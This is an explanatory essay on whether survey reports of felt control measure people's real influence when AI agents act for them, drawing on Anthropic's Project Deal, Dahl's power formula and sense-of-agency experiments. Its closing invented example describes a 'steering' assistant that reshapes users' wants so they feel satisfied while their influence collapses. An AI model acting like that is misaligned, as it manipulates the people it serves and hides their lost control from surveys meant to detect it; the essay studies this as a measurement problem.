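# Can People's Reports of Control Show How Much Influence They Have When AI Acts for Them?

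## What survey questions about control ask, and what a valid answer would show

In surveys of perceived control, people judge how much they influence what happens in their work, their lives or their country's politics. Sociologists, psychologists and political scientists have used these surveys for more than half a century, mostly to study stress at work, well-being and trust in government. If people hand over more decisions to AI systems, their answers might also show whether they still influence the results. That depends on how closely people's reports of control match the actual effect of their wishes. Delegation, which here means letting an AI system make or carry out decisions for someone, can weaken that match.

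Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial in December 2025 in which the company's AI model Claude bought and sold belongings for 69 employees. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they would sell, at what price, what they hoped to buy and how they wanted it to bargain. After that, nobody could intervene. The Claude agents negotiated with each other and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met to hand over the goods.

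One participant, Brian, told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first" when buying. If someone had asked him afterwards how much control he had over the prices he paid, he might reasonably have said a great deal, since he had given clear instructions and an agent had bargained for him. Yet buyers who gave such instructions did not pay significantly less than buyers who gave none. Sellers who asked for toughness got roughly $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had named in the interview. So sellers' asking prices seem to have affected what they received, while the style of bargaining had hardly any effect. The evidence is thin, because participants chose their own instructions and a study of 69 people could easily miss a modest effect.

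Anthropic asked participants how fair and how satisfying the deals were, but not about control. Their answers did not reflect a difference that the experimenters had created. In some copies of the market, the experimenters randomly assigned each person a stronger or a weaker version of Claude as their representative. The stronger version got $2.68 more for the same item when selling, yet participants rated the fairness of its deals at 4.05 and of the weaker version's at 4.06, on a seven-point scale with 4 as the even-handed midpoint. Fairness differs from control, and both parties can consider a low price fair. Still, people who saw only the finished deals had little basis for noticing the difference.

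### Three families of question

Researchers who study work ask about decision latitude or task discretion, the freedom to decide what to do in a job and how to do it. In the Job Content Questionnaire, which Robert Karasek developed to study strain at work, employees agree or disagree with "My job allows me to make a lot of decisions on my own". In Britain's Skills and Employment Survey, workers rate how much influence they personally have over how hard they work and how they do their tasks. These questions are narrow enough that an observer who spent a week in the workplace could form an opinion about whether the answers were right.

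Questions about life as a whole offer no such check. The best known is the World Values Survey's *How much freedom of choice and control (Q48)* (2024). *Constructing General Human Agency Indicators (GHAIs) and a General Personal Agency Scale* (D'Italia and Okulicz-Kozaryn, 2024) reprints its wording. Respondents first learn that some people feel they have completely free choice, while others feel that "what they do has no real effect on what happens to them". They then pick a number from 1 ("none at all") to 10 ("a great deal") for "how much freedom of choice and control" they feel they have over the way their life turns out. The phrase "no real effect" is nearly a causal claim, but respondents rate only how much freedom and control they feel they have.

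Burchardt, Evans and Holder (2010), in *Measuring Inequality*, tested a version of this question for the British government, with a ten-step ladder instead of the bare scale. They interviewed 34 people and had them explain their answers. Some respondents thought of the government's control over everyone, and one asked whether the question was about people doing whatever they like. A self-employed man felt free because he could drop his responsibilities if he chose, but four other self-employed people felt they had to take whatever work came. One woman scored herself high because she alone decided what to buy, though she had very little money.

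In politics, the classic wording is "People like me don't have any say about what the government does", from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of US voters. Political scientists read disagreement as a sign of external political efficacy, the belief that government responds to people like oneself. The phrase "people like me" matters because it refers to a group. A respondent who knows that one voter has almost no effect on a national decision can still disagree, because a few million similar voters do have an effect.

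### Influence as a difference between two probabilities

To judge any of these answers, one needs a definition of the thing they might be tracking. Influence, or actual control, is how much an outcome would change if what the person wanted changed and all else stayed the same:

I = P(outcome | person wants it) − P(outcome | person does not want it)

Here P(outcome | person wants it) is the probability of the outcome given that the person wants it. Suppose a woman lets an agent deal with her old bicycle. If she wants it sold, the agent sells it by Friday with probability 0.9. If she wants to keep it, the agent misreads her and sells it with probability 0.1. Her influence is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the agent instead sells anything she mentions, the bicycle is sold with probability 0.9 whatever she wants, so her influence is zero. With either agent, if she wants the bicycle sold, it will most likely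 be sold by Friday, so she can't tell from that experience which agent she had.

The formula adapts an older one from political science. In *The Concept of Power*, Dahl measured A's power over B as M = p1 − p2, where p1 is the probability that B responds in a certain way if A does something and p2 is the probability if A does not. If a president's televised appeal raises the chance that the Senate will vote for a tax rise from 0.1 to 0.4, the president's power in that matter is 0.3. If a teacher's threat to fail a student raises the chance that he reads a book from 0.01 to 0.99, the teacher's power is 0.98. Dahl also imagined standing on a street corner and "commanding" all drivers to keep to the right. He has no power over them, because they would keep to the right anyway.

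Dahl compared what happens when A acts with what happens when A does not. For delegation, we need to compare what happens when the person wants different things, because a person who delegates may do nothing at all. For example, an assistant that has learned someone's tastes could order the right groceries without being asked. *Concepts and Measures of Agency* (Alkire, 2008) discusses a distinction by the economist Amartya Sen that covers this case. A person has direct control when they make the choice themselves. They have effective power when the result is in line with what they would have chosen "and because of it", whoever made the choice. The formula counts both direct control and effective power.

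Common survey questions are better at detecting direct control than influence exercised through others. Interviewers for the Demographic and Health Surveys, which cover households in developing countries, ask who usually makes decisions about things like health care and large purchases. Alkire points out that a woman who leaves a decision to her husband may prefer it that way, so other researchers have recommended a follow-up question, "if you wished to make decisions with respect to X, could you?" The employees in Anthropic's market would have had to answer no once trading began. They could still have had a lot of influence if the interviews before trading had conveyed their wishes and the agents had acted on them.

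The formula is hard to apply for two reasons. First, on any one occasion a person either wants the outcome or does not, so a researcher sees only one side of the subtraction and has to estimate the other from repeated trials or from other people. Second, people who want to sell a bicycle differ from people who want to keep one, and raw frequencies reflect those differences as well as people's influence.

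The other difficulty is that people's wants may come from the advice they receive. Dahl describes a company president whose employees follow every new policy as soon as he announces it. An investigation then finds that the head of sales had proposed each policy to him first. Measured from the announcement, the president's influence is close to 1. Someone who accepts an AI assistant's recommendations is in much the same position, so a researcher has to decide whether to measure influence using what the person wanted before the advice or after it.

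Felt control is a person's own judgement of how far they bring an outcome about; psychologists call the experience the sense of agency. Reported control is the answer they give when asked about it. Influence can affect felt control, and felt control can affect the answer, but other things can affect both. An answer is inflated when reported control is higher than influence warrants, and deflated when it is lower. A single answer can't reveal either error, because a 7 on a ten-point scale doesn't mean an influence of 0.7. Errors show up when people with equal influence give different answers, or when answers stay the same after influence changes.

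### Two reasons for asking

Some researchers study the feeling of control for its own sake. Wang and Pushkarna (2026), in *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, built a tool for making images, stories and video. The AI model lays out its assumptions, and the user corrects them before it generates anything. The researchers wanted to know whether this supports "the feeling of being in control of one's own actions and their outcomes". They chose to collect ratings and no objective measure because, they argue, felt agency does not reliably match what a person contributed and cannot be calculated from how the work is divided between user and machine.

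Eight colleagues tried the tool for half an hour and rated its effect from 1 (diminished) through 3 (no change) to 5 (augmented). The average rating was 4.09 for sense of agency and 2.75 for authorship. Because the study had no comparison group and all eight participants came from one institution, Wang and Pushkarna treat the results as a source of hypotheses. One participant had picked from a list of options at every step and by the end did not know "if this was what I wanted in the first place". For Wang and Pushkarna's purpose, that remark is a finding about experience, regardless of how much the participant actually influenced the picture. A design that made people feel in charge without giving them more influence would also count as a success by this measure, which is a good reason not to use it to measure influence.

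Other researchers want to use the answer as a sign of influence. Some of them worry that people could lose influence over work, markets and government through many small acts of delegation, with no single event to mark the loss. Surveys that have asked the public the same question for decades are among the few tools that might detect such a slow change, if the answers change with influence at all.

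### What makes an answer valid

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) gives the definition of validity that best fits this problem: a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. A mercury thermometer is valid for measuring temperature because mercury expands as it gets hotter. Likewise, a control question is valid for measuring felt control if differences in how much control people feel cause differences in their answers, and valid for measuring influence if differences in their influence do.

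Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *Valid for What?*, asks how much of the variation in a measure must come from the attribute it is meant to measure. Requiring all of it to would disqualify every test in the social sciences. But if any causal link were enough, a travel survey would pass as an intelligence test, because intelligence has some effect on income and income affects holiday travel. The more causal steps there are between an attribute and a measure, the more other causes affect the measure. A report of control is one step from the feeling of control and two from influence, so it can more easily be a valid measure of the feeling.

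His own answer is that validity depends on the purpose, and his example is a seventeen-item depression questionnaire. Researchers can use it to conclude that one region has more depression than another if its scores rank people correctly and the two regions' scores meet certain conditions. But it may fail in a trial of a new antidepressant, because some of the items are about sleep, and a sleeping pill that did nothing for depression would improve the score. Reports of control have at least four uses that differ in this way.

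A rating can show how much control one person has only if their 6 stands for the same amount of control as anyone else's 6. Burchardt and colleagues compared a woman on incapacity benefit, who gave herself a 6 for control over her health, with a younger woman who trained nearly every day for sports events and gave herself an 8. They concluded that a change in one person's answers over time may be more informative than a difference between two people. Survey researchers can partly correct for differences in how people use the scale by having everyone rate the same invented characters, a method known as anchoring vignettes.

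When a survey compares groups, personal quirks in how people answer matter less because they tend to average out, unless they differ systematically between the groups. Comparing two regions is fairly safe if people in both understand the question alike. Comparing people who use AI agents with people who do not is riskier, because quick replies, polished drafts and on-time deliveries may make users feel more in control while their influence stays the same or falls. Evidence that this comparison is valid has to rule that out. A high correlation between the control question and other questions about control would not do so, because the same conveniences could raise the answers to all of them.

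A survey question that everyone misreads in the same way every year can still yield a sound trend. The other influences on the answers, apart from what the question is meant to measure, must also stay the same. Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking psychological measurement*, distinguish the validity a test could have from the validity its scores achieve in a given sample. On that view, good results for a question in the 1990s do not show that its scores are valid for a population that has since handed its shopping and correspondence to software. Researchers would have to test the question again in the new conditions.

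To detect who has lost control, a researcher needs a cut-off, and every cut-off trades sensitivity, the share of real cases it flags, against specificity, the share of other people it correctly leaves unflagged. Larroulet Philippi considers measuring the strength of the causal link by subtracting two probabilities, as Dahl did, and shows that the result equals sensitivity plus specificity minus one. A question with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.5 therefore gets the same result as one with those figures reversed, though the first is far better for finding every real case and the second for ensuring that the people flagged are real cases.

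When the World Values Survey interviewed 2,012 people in Singapore in 2019 and 2020, 9% placed themselves at 4 or below on the choice-and-control scale, 38% at 6 or below, and 46% at 7 or 8. A cut-off at 4 would identify a group small enough to interview again, but a cut-off at 6 would include more than a third of the population, most of whom may have no problem. Neither would identify the woman whose agent sells everything she mentions if she is pleased with the sale and answers 8.

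## How people judge their own control

The woman who answers 8 has to infer her influence from the message she typed, the buyer at the door and the money, because she never observed the influence itself. Psychologists have mostly studied such judgements in small actions, such as pressing a key or moving a mouse, and they distinguish two processes. While we act, the brain compares the result it expected with what happens. Afterwards, we infer from the circumstances whether we caused the result.

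### Comparing the expected with the actual result

An entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the comparator model. When someone reaches for a cup, the brain sends a command to the muscles and, at the same time, a copy to an internal model of the arm, which predicts the arm's path. The brain then compares this prediction with what the senses register. If the two match, the person feels that the movement was their own. If they differ because somebody jogged the person's elbow, the person attributes the difference to an outside cause.

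People can tell which object they are controlling even when their influence is small, as long as they can move and watch at the same time. Veillette, Ho and Nusbaum (2024), in *Metacognition bridges experiences and beliefs in sense of agency*, showed 195 people two dots moving around a screen for four seconds and asked which one their mouse was affecting. Trials in which the mouse determined a quarter of the dot's path were so easy that the researchers used them as attention checks. They then reduced the mouse's share until each participant was right three times out of four.

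In four seconds, a participant can test their control by pushing left, then right, and seeing which dot follows. They see both terms of the subtraction in the influence formula, whereas someone who delegates a sale sees only one.

The model has gaps even for simple movements. When prediction and result match perfectly, the difference between them is zero, and it is unclear how the absence of a signal could produce a positive feeling of having done something. People also conclude afterwards that they caused events they had not predicted. Delegation adds another gap. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of someone who clicks a button on a travel website to organise a trip overseas. The comparison can confirm that the finger pressed the button, but not that the site booked the trip the person wanted, so any feeling of control over the trip has to come from somewhere else.

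### Inferring control from the circumstances

Wegner and Wheatley (1999), in *Apparent Mental Causation*, describe someone in a park on a windless day who thinks that a certain branch is about to move, and then it moves. If this happened twice, the person would probably begin to feel that they were moving it. They would not feel this if the branch moved before the thought, if something else moved instead, or if a lumberjack was visibly shaking the tree. From cases like this, they derive three conditions for feeling that a thought caused an event. The thought must come shortly before the event (priority), fit the event (consistency), and be the only apparent cause (exclusivity).

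For an action to feel like one's own, the thought of it must come shortly before it (priority). By one estimate, based on how quickly attention wanders and short-term memory fades, the limit is somewhere between three and thirty seconds. A plan made days in advance does little for the feeling unless it comes back to mind at the moment of action. The result must also fit the thought (consistency), which explains why dowsers think that the stick moves by itself. Small wrist movements turn it in ways they can't foresee, so the result doesn't fit anything they had in mind. People usually picture success before they try, so success fits the thought and feels like their own doing, even when it isn't. Depressed people picture success less often and are less prone to this error.

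To test priority, Wegner and Wheatley ran the I Spy study with 51 students. Each student sat opposite a confederate, an assistant posing as another student. The two rested their fingertips on a small board mounted on a computer mouse and together moved a cursor around a picture of about fifty toys. Every thirty seconds or so they stopped, and the student marked on a line how far they had intended the stop, from "I allowed the stop to happen" (0) to "I intended to make the stop" (100). Through headphones the student heard the names of objects, such as "swan". On four trials, the confederate followed secret instructions to stop the cursor on the named object. The student heard the object's name 30 seconds before the stop, 5 seconds before, 1 second before or 1 second after.

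Students claimed more intention for these forced stops when they heard the word 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop than when they heard it too early or too late. The statistical support is modest. The confederate often failed to force the stop, which left between 27 and 40 usable answers for each timing, and only eight students gave usable answers for all four timings. Students also said that they had often searched the picture for the object they heard named, so finding it just as the cursor landed on it may have produced the feeling of intention.

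In Wegner and Wheatley's experiment, students gave a mean intention rating of 52 to stops the confederate had forced and 56 to stops the confederate had left to them. They therefore rated stops that someone else had made almost as highly as their own. Wegner and Wheatley also found that students had not steered towards the named objects on the free trials. Their stops averaged 7.60 centimetres from an object they had just heard named, and 7.83 centimetres when the word referred to nothing on the screen. The scale measured intention, which is not quite control, but it is hard to see how anyone could have worked out the difference in influence from the ratings.

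People also make the opposite mistake, partly crediting someone else with their own actions when that person is a plausible cause. In another experiment, by Wegner and Fuller, students placed their fingers under a partner's and answered easy yes-or-no questions on the partner's behalf, supposedly by sensing tiny movements in the partner's muscles. The partner heard none of the questions, so the students' answers, 87% of them correct, came entirely from their own knowledge. They still credited the partner with 37% of the influence over the answers.

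Wegner and Wheatley also argue that conscious thoughts never cause actions, a claim far stronger than their experiment with a cursor and a picture of toys could support. For surveys, it is enough to accept their weaker claim that the experience can indicate, but not prove, that a person's mind caused an action. It isn't proof because all three conditions concern what the person thought and what then happened, which is only one of the two cases we must compare to judge influence.

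Suppose an AI agent sells anything its owner mentions, and she mentions a bicycle she wants to sell. Her wish came before the sale and matched it, so only the agent's visible work counts against her feeling that she caused the sale. A less visible agent that reminded her of her request just before announcing the sale would come close to meeting all three of the theory's conditions for that feeling. Her influence would still be zero, because the agent would have sold the bicycle whatever she said about it. This is an extrapolation, since nobody in these experiments delegated anything to software, but it follows directly from the theory.

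### The illusion of control

The best-known evidence that people overrate their control comes from gambling. Langer (1975), in *The Illusion of Control*, defined the illusion as expecting personal success more than the objective probability warrants. Langer added features of games of skill to games of pure chance, such as a choice of lottery ticket or a nervous opponent at cards. People who had picked their own ticket were twice as likely to refuse to sell it as people who had received one at random. In the last of the six studies, which Clark and Wohl (2021) review, some participants learned their ticket's three numbers one at a time over successive days, and others learned them all at once. On the day of the draw, they could swap their ticket for one in a lottery with obviously better odds. Among those who had learned the numbers gradually, 64% kept their original ticket, compared with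 32% of those who had learned them all at once.

Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control*, point out that people may keep a ticket they chose without believing they control the draw. They may like the player or symbol on it, or fear they would regret giving it up if it won. The paper reports 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 participants. In one, people either chose three numbers from one to six or received three at random, then rated their chance of winning on a nine-point scale. Those who chose gave an average rating of 5.49, compared with 5.45 for those who didn't. In another, participants could bet part of a 50-cent bonus on a number, and both groups bet 21 cents on average.

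When choosers did feel luckier, Klusowski and colleagues traced the difference to beliefs people already had. Suppose three tickets are equally likely to win, but a few people are convinced that the middle one is lucky. If they can choose, they take it and rate their chances highly. If the experimenter hands out the tickets at random, most of them get a different one. Choosers as a group then look more confident, even though choosing didn't change anyone's beliefs. People did notice when a choice really improved their odds.

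Another version of the illusion has replicated better. In 1975 Langer and Jane Roth found that people who often guessed right early in a series of chance events came to think they had some control over them. Eben, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment online with a preregistered plan in *Outcome sequences and illusion of control* (2022). FORRT's *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, an entry in a database of replications, lists this replication as successful with a smaller effect than expected, and a follow-up as mixed. So success seems to raise people's sense of control more reliably than choice does, which matters when an assistant is good at producing successful results.

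### Too much at the bottom, too little at the top

In experiments on chance events, people have no real control, so any error in judging it must be an overestimate. Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, therefore also studied people who did have control. In their experiment, as summarised by Collins (2016) in *The illusion of the illusion of control*, participants clicked a mouse to change the colour of a screen, and the click worked 0%, 15%, 85% or 100% of the time. They overestimated their control at 0% and 15%, underestimated it at 85%, and were about right at 100%.

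After other researchers accused Gino, a co-author of this paper, of falsifying data in several other papers, which she denies, a group of her co-authors set up the Many Co-Authors project to document who had handled the data in their joint work. According to the project's *Keeping The Illusion Of Control Under Control*, Gino handled all the data files for this paper's three studies. Moore reports that he and others have since repeated the second study directly and largely reproduced its results. The pattern is also what one would expect from anyone estimating something without full information.

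*Overconfidence over the lifespan* explains why people's estimates of their own performance drift towards the middle of the range on average, and the same reasoning applies to estimates of control. Unless the estimates correlate perfectly with the truth, some of them will be wrong. When the truth is near the top of the range, there is much more room to be wrong below it than above it, and the reverse holds near the bottom. This happens even if people are neither vain nor modest.

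What this does to a survey is easiest to see with invented numbers. Let both quantities run from 0 to 1, and suppose that

felt control = 0.3 + 0.4 × influence

A person whose influence is 0.8 has a feeling of control of 0.62. If their influence falls by 0.6 to 0.2, a loss of three quarters, their feeling of control falls by only 0.24, to 0.38. On a scale from 1 to 10, that is a drop from about 6.6 to about 4.4. Feeling and influence match only at 0.5. People with more influence than that report less control than they have, and people with less influence report more, even though everyone uses the same rule.

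Compression like this preserves trends as long as the rule stays the same, but it makes them harder to detect. If a difference shrinks to 0.4 times its size, a researcher needs about six times as many respondents to find it with the same confidence (1 ÷ 0.4² = 6.25), because answers also vary for other reasons.

The greater danger is that the rule could change. If convenient assistance raised the constant from 0.3 to 0.5, influence could fall from 0.8 to 0.3 while felt control stayed at 0.62. The relation between influence and felt control may also not be a straight line. Participants whose clicks always worked judged their control correctly, whereas the invented rule would give them 0.7. Perhaps complete control is easy to recognise because a single failure would disprove it. People whose assistant gets most things right are in the 85% case, where judgement was worse.

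### When ratings follow the facts

The multiplier of 0.4 stands for how much people's judgements respond to the facts, and under good conditions they respond strongly. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, put 13 people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA in front of a simple flight simulator. None had particular expertise in controlling an aircraft. They watched their plane follow a set route until another plane appeared in the way, which the system always detected and marked with a red circle. Somebody or something then had to choose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and press a button to carry it out. The researchers varied how many of these steps they automated:

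| Automation level | Chooses the heading | Sets the heading | Presses the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Participant | Participant | Participant |
| Automatic decision | System | Participant | Participant |
| Automatic decision and setting | System | System | Participant |
| Full automatic control | System | System | System |

Every participant completed all four levels in random order, with nine conflicts at each. After each level, they rated how strongly they felt that they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 to 3. The ratings fell at every step from the top row to the bottom, and each drop was statistically significant. Only thirteen people took part, but each person's ratings were compared across all four levels, and the effect was large. This is the clearest case here of reported control following a change that experimenters made.

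Conditions were about as favourable to accurate ratings as they could be. Participants saw each step and knew whether they or the system had performed it, so they could have rated their control by counting their own steps, without consulting any feeling. Because they knew which other causes were involved, Wegner's exclusivity condition was also met. They experienced the four levels one after another, which made the contrast hard to miss, and gave their ratings within moments of the last manoeuvre.

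The ratings also followed the amount of work participants did more closely than the influence they had. In the third row, the system chose and set the heading, but the plane turned only if the participant pressed the button. Participants had as much influence over whether the plane turned as they did with full operator control, yet they gave a lower rating. They had less influence over which way it turned, so the lower rating was reasonable if that was what they had in mind. A single question about "causing the manoeuvre" can't show which kind of influence they were rating.

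Someone who delegates to an AI agent, like the employees in Anthropic's market, often has no list of steps to count. Wider research on automation has found more mixed results than the flight simulator suggests. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) lists several studies in which automation lowered people's sense of control and others in which automation raised it, including a game in which the computer helped by ignoring the player's wrong commands.

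### Temporal binding

Because ratings depend heavily on what people notice and how they read the question, psychologists have looked for a measure that doesn't involve asking people about their control. The most widely used is temporal binding, also called intentional binding. In the standard experiment, participants watch a fast-moving clock hand and press a key whenever they like, and a tone sounds a quarter of a second later. They then report where the hand was at the keypress or at the tone. Compared with trials in which the key makes no sound or the tone comes by itself, people place the keypress slightly later and the tone slightly earlier, so the interval between them seems shorter. In early experiments this did not happen when the participant's finger moved involuntarily, so researchers took the shortened interval as a sign of the sense of agency.

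The flight simulator results seemed to support that. On each trial, participants also estimated the time between the button press and the message telling them whether the conflict was resolved. The more steps the system took over, the longer the interval seemed, and each person's longer estimates closely matched their lower ratings (the average correlation was −0.84, with four pairs of values per person). At the shortest delay, three quarters of a second, automation made no significant difference to the estimates. The fully automatic condition is hard to compare with the rest because it had no button press, so participants timed the interval from a light and a sound.

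Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency*, found that the two measures moved in opposite directions. Participants watched a circle grow on their screens and pressed a key to stop it before it turned red, losing fewer points if they timed it well. In some blocks they worked alone. In others they had a partner called Bobby, a smiling face run by a simple program, which on 30% of trials would stop the circle late in its growth if the participant had not already done so. In a third kind, they only watched the circle stop by itself. After each trial they estimated the time between a tone and a change in the circle's colour by holding down a key for that long, and rated their control over the outcome from 1 to 100.

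The researchers analysed the 123 participants with usable data, including only trials on which the participants themselves had acted. The average rating was 68.7 alone and 63.5 with Bobby. But the interval seemed shorter with Bobby, as participants reproduced 91% of its true length, compared with 98% alone. Binding is usually interpreted in a way that would mean their sense of agency was stronger with Bobby. A second experiment with 102 participants found the same pattern, with ratings of 71.6 alone and 62.0 with Bobby. It also included blocks in which Bobby watched but could not act, and in those blocks neither measure differed reliably from working alone.

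Le and colleagues suggest that ratings of control and binding reflect different processes. When people rate their control, they consciously divide responsibility with anyone else who could have acted. Binding reflects a more automatic process, and it is stronger when people act even though they could have left the task to their partner.

Under the influence formula, participants acting alone had an influence close to 1 on whether the circle stopped, because it stopped only if they pressed the key. With Bobby, it would sometimes have stopped anyway, so their influence was roughly 0.7. A modest fall in reported control was therefore correct. When Bobby only watched, neither influence nor the ratings changed. On this reading, answers to the question about control matched influence better than the indirect measure did. The ratings also look compressed, since people who only watched the circle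 stop by itself rated their control at 32 out of 100 on average, when the correct rating was the bottom of the scale.

The evidence that binding rose is weaker than the evidence that ratings fell. The researchers call it anecdotal in the first experiment, and pooling the two experiments only just brings it to the threshold they had set for support. But even if binding did not change while ratings fell, that would be a problem for anyone who wants to measure binding instead of asking people about their control.

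Psychologists also disagree about what binding measures. Some experiments have found it between causally linked events without any intentional action. One found it to be about as strong for involuntary movements as for voluntary ones, though a later experiment found a difference. If these findings hold, binding may reflect the belief that one event caused another, whoever did it. Defenders reply that researchers can isolate what intention adds by carefully comparing conditions that have the same causal link. Le and colleagues included a matched condition for that reason, but still describe binding as a proxy with limitations. Veillette and colleagues go further and treat it as an experience that often accompanies intentional action, whether or not people judge that they were in control.

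Control ratings predicted people's behavior better than binding scores did in at least one comparison. In *Let Me Take The Wheel*, players of a card-guessing game could pay for a form of control that did not affect their chances. The more often players paid, the higher they rated their control on a separate task, but their binding scores had no significant relation to paying.

A simpler objection for delegation is that binding concerns intervals of a fraction of a second to a few seconds between an act and its effect. A woman who asks an agent on Monday to sell her bicycle and hears on Friday that it has been sold has no such interval to misjudge.

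### From single acts to a general answer

Most surveys ask people how much control they have over their job or life as a whole, rather than over a single manoeuvre or circle. These overall judgements might be the sum of many small ones. Veillette and colleagues tested this idea by giving people who had done the dot task 13 statements about their general sense of agency. The questionnaire produces one score for positive beliefs about being in control and another for negative beliefs about lacking it.

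People who needed a larger share of control before they could spot their own dot held more negative beliefs. Their positive beliefs had no clear relation to how well they spotted it. The researchers also had people rate their confidence after each choice, to measure how well they could tell their good judgements from their guesses. When the researchers took that ability into account, the link between spotting the dot and negative beliefs almost disappeared.

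These are correlations from one online sample, and the task involved a dot on a screen, which is very different from a career. But they suggest that a person's general answer about control depends on how well they can assess their own past judgements. Of two employees with the same influence over their work, the one who is worse at telling when they were guessing may well report less control.

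## How good assistance raises felt control

People who use an assistant usually know whether they got what they wanted, but rarely know how much their own instructions contributed. If they judge their control mainly by results, an assistant that improves the results will lead them to report more control, regardless of how it affects their influence. Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015) tested this in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* with a computer that secretly ignored people's mistakes.

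Seventeen students steered a white dot into a square in one corner of a screen as quickly as they could. The dot moved constantly, and each press of the right or left key turned it ten degrees clockwise or anticlockwise after a delay of 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds, depending on the trial. On half of the 60 trials, the computer carried out every command. On the others, whenever the dot was already heading within 90 degrees of the square, the computer ignored commands that would have turned it away. The researchers told the students only that the dot would sometimes respond late or escape their control. After each trial, the students rated how much control they had over the dot, from 1 to 9.

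At the two longer delays, the students got the dot to the square sooner with the computer's help, and they gave higher ratings than when it followed every command. The computer had ignored 43.5% of their commands at 400 milliseconds and 50.4% at 700, but only one student noticed. At the shortest delay, the students steered well enough alone that the help made no significant difference to their speed. Their ratings were nearly the same with and without it, although the computer had ignored 31.5% of their commands.

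Wen and colleagues explain this as goal-directed inference. A person who controls the dot should be able to get it into the square, so people who get it there conclude that they control it, even though it can get there for other reasons. The students' ratings fell steeply as the delay grew, so they did pay attention to the link between keys and dot. But when the delay made it hard to match a keypress with a turn, they relied more on how well the task was going. In a statistical model of the data, the help affected ratings only through performance. The model does not prove this, because the researchers did not vary performance separately from the help.

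When someone delegates a task to an AI agent, the results can come hours or days later, and one instruction can set off hundreds of actions. If the explanation also holds there, results should affect people's judgements even more than they did with the dot.

### Responses that change nothing

The effect does not seem to depend on people being unaware of the help. Nakashima and Kumada (2022), in *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, cite an experiment by Inoue and colleagues in which people felt more control with a computer's help even though they knew about it. In their own experiments, Nakashima and Kumada raised felt control without improving the results.

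In the first experiment, 24 volunteers watched a black circle cross the screen and pressed a key once to brake it, trying to stop it in a marked goal area. On 90 of the 105 trials in each block, the circle stopped by itself somewhere near the goal, whatever the volunteer did. The researchers had told the volunteers that such trials would occur. On half of these automatic trials, the circle flashed white at the moment of the keypress. Volunteers then rated from 0 to 10 how far they had stopped the circle themselves. The average rating was 6.08 with the flash and 5.82 without it. When the circle flashed at random moments instead, the flash lowered the rating from 5.91 to 5.54. In a second experiment with new volunteers, flashes at the keypress again raised the rating, from 5.07 to 5.51. When a separate square appeared above the circle instead, the rise was not statistically significant.

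These effects are small, but the circle flashed only on trials that volunteers did not control, so anyone who kept track could have worked out that a flash meant they had no control. The flash still raised their ratings. Even without it, volunteers in the first experiment gave 5.82 to stops they had not caused and 6.80 to stops they had caused, when the correct answers were close to opposite ends of the scale.

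In a third experiment, the volunteers knew that they controlled every stop, and the flash made no difference. Nakashima and Kumada suggest that when people know a system may be in control, they look for signs that it is, and take a response to their own action as a sign that it isn't. Similarly, an AI agent that immediately acknowledges every instruction might make its user feel more in control, whether or not it then acts on the instruction. But the volunteers in these experiments delegated no more than a keypress.

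In 2018 Vaccaro and colleagues gave people a slider that supposedly adjusted how popular the posts in their Twitter feed were, but for some of them it only shuffled the feed. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) report in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* that the fake slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale compared with no slider, and that users easily explained away posts that did not fit the setting. But this result is about satisfaction rather than felt control, and people might find a shuffled feed more interesting.

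Hsu and colleagues, including Vaccaro, therefore ran a larger study that also asked about control. They had 762 US adults browse a feed for a minute with a working slider, a fake one, a button that swapped the first two threads, or no setting. Satisfaction differed between groups by at most the equivalent of about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. Most people ignored the settings, and only 28% of those with the fake slider touched it. Using it was associated with a rise in the estimated probability of feeling in control from 8% to 12%. The working slider, which gave people some real influence over the feed, was associated with no larger a rise. Both estimates are uncertain, and participants chose whether to use the slider, so the users may have differed from the others to begin with.

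### Two assistants with satisfied users

An invented example shows how a survey could mislead. Suppose people want a holiday either by the sea (A) or in the mountains (B), and half want each. Booking is confusing, so those who want the sea get it with probability 0.6, and those who want the mountains end up by the sea with probability 0.2. Their influence is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The share who get their wish is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 70%.

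A steering assistant books a trip to the sea with probability 0.9 for people who want one and 0.85 for people who don't. It also describes the sea so attractively that 90% of people come to want the trip. A faithful assistant changes nobody's mind and books the trip with probability 0.9 for people who want it and 0.1 for people who don't.

| | No help | Steering assistant | Faithful assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
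| P(sea, if the person wants the sea) | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| P(sea, if the person wants the mountains) | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.1 |
| Share who want the sea | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Influence | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Share who get what they want | 70% | 82.5% | 90% |
| Share who get what they wanted before any help | 70% | 50.5% | 90% |

With either assistant, more people get what they want than before. Anyone who infers control from success will therefore report more control with either one, even though the steering assistant has cut influence to an eighth of its former level and the faithful one has doubled it.

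A faithful assistant that makes more mistakes, with probabilities of 0.825 and 0.175, satisfies 82.5% of its users, the same share as the steering assistant, so a researcher can't reliably tell the two kinds of assistant apart by the gap between 82.5% and 90%. The faithful assistant's users have an influence of 0.65. As long as wants are evenly split, influence can be calculated from the success rate, because the share of users who get their wish is exactly (1 + influence) ÷ 2. For the steering assistant, this calculation also gives 0.65, which is thirteen times too high because the assistant has changed what people want. In the extreme case, an assistant could persuade everyone to want the sea and send everyone there. All of its users would be satisfied, and none would have any influence.

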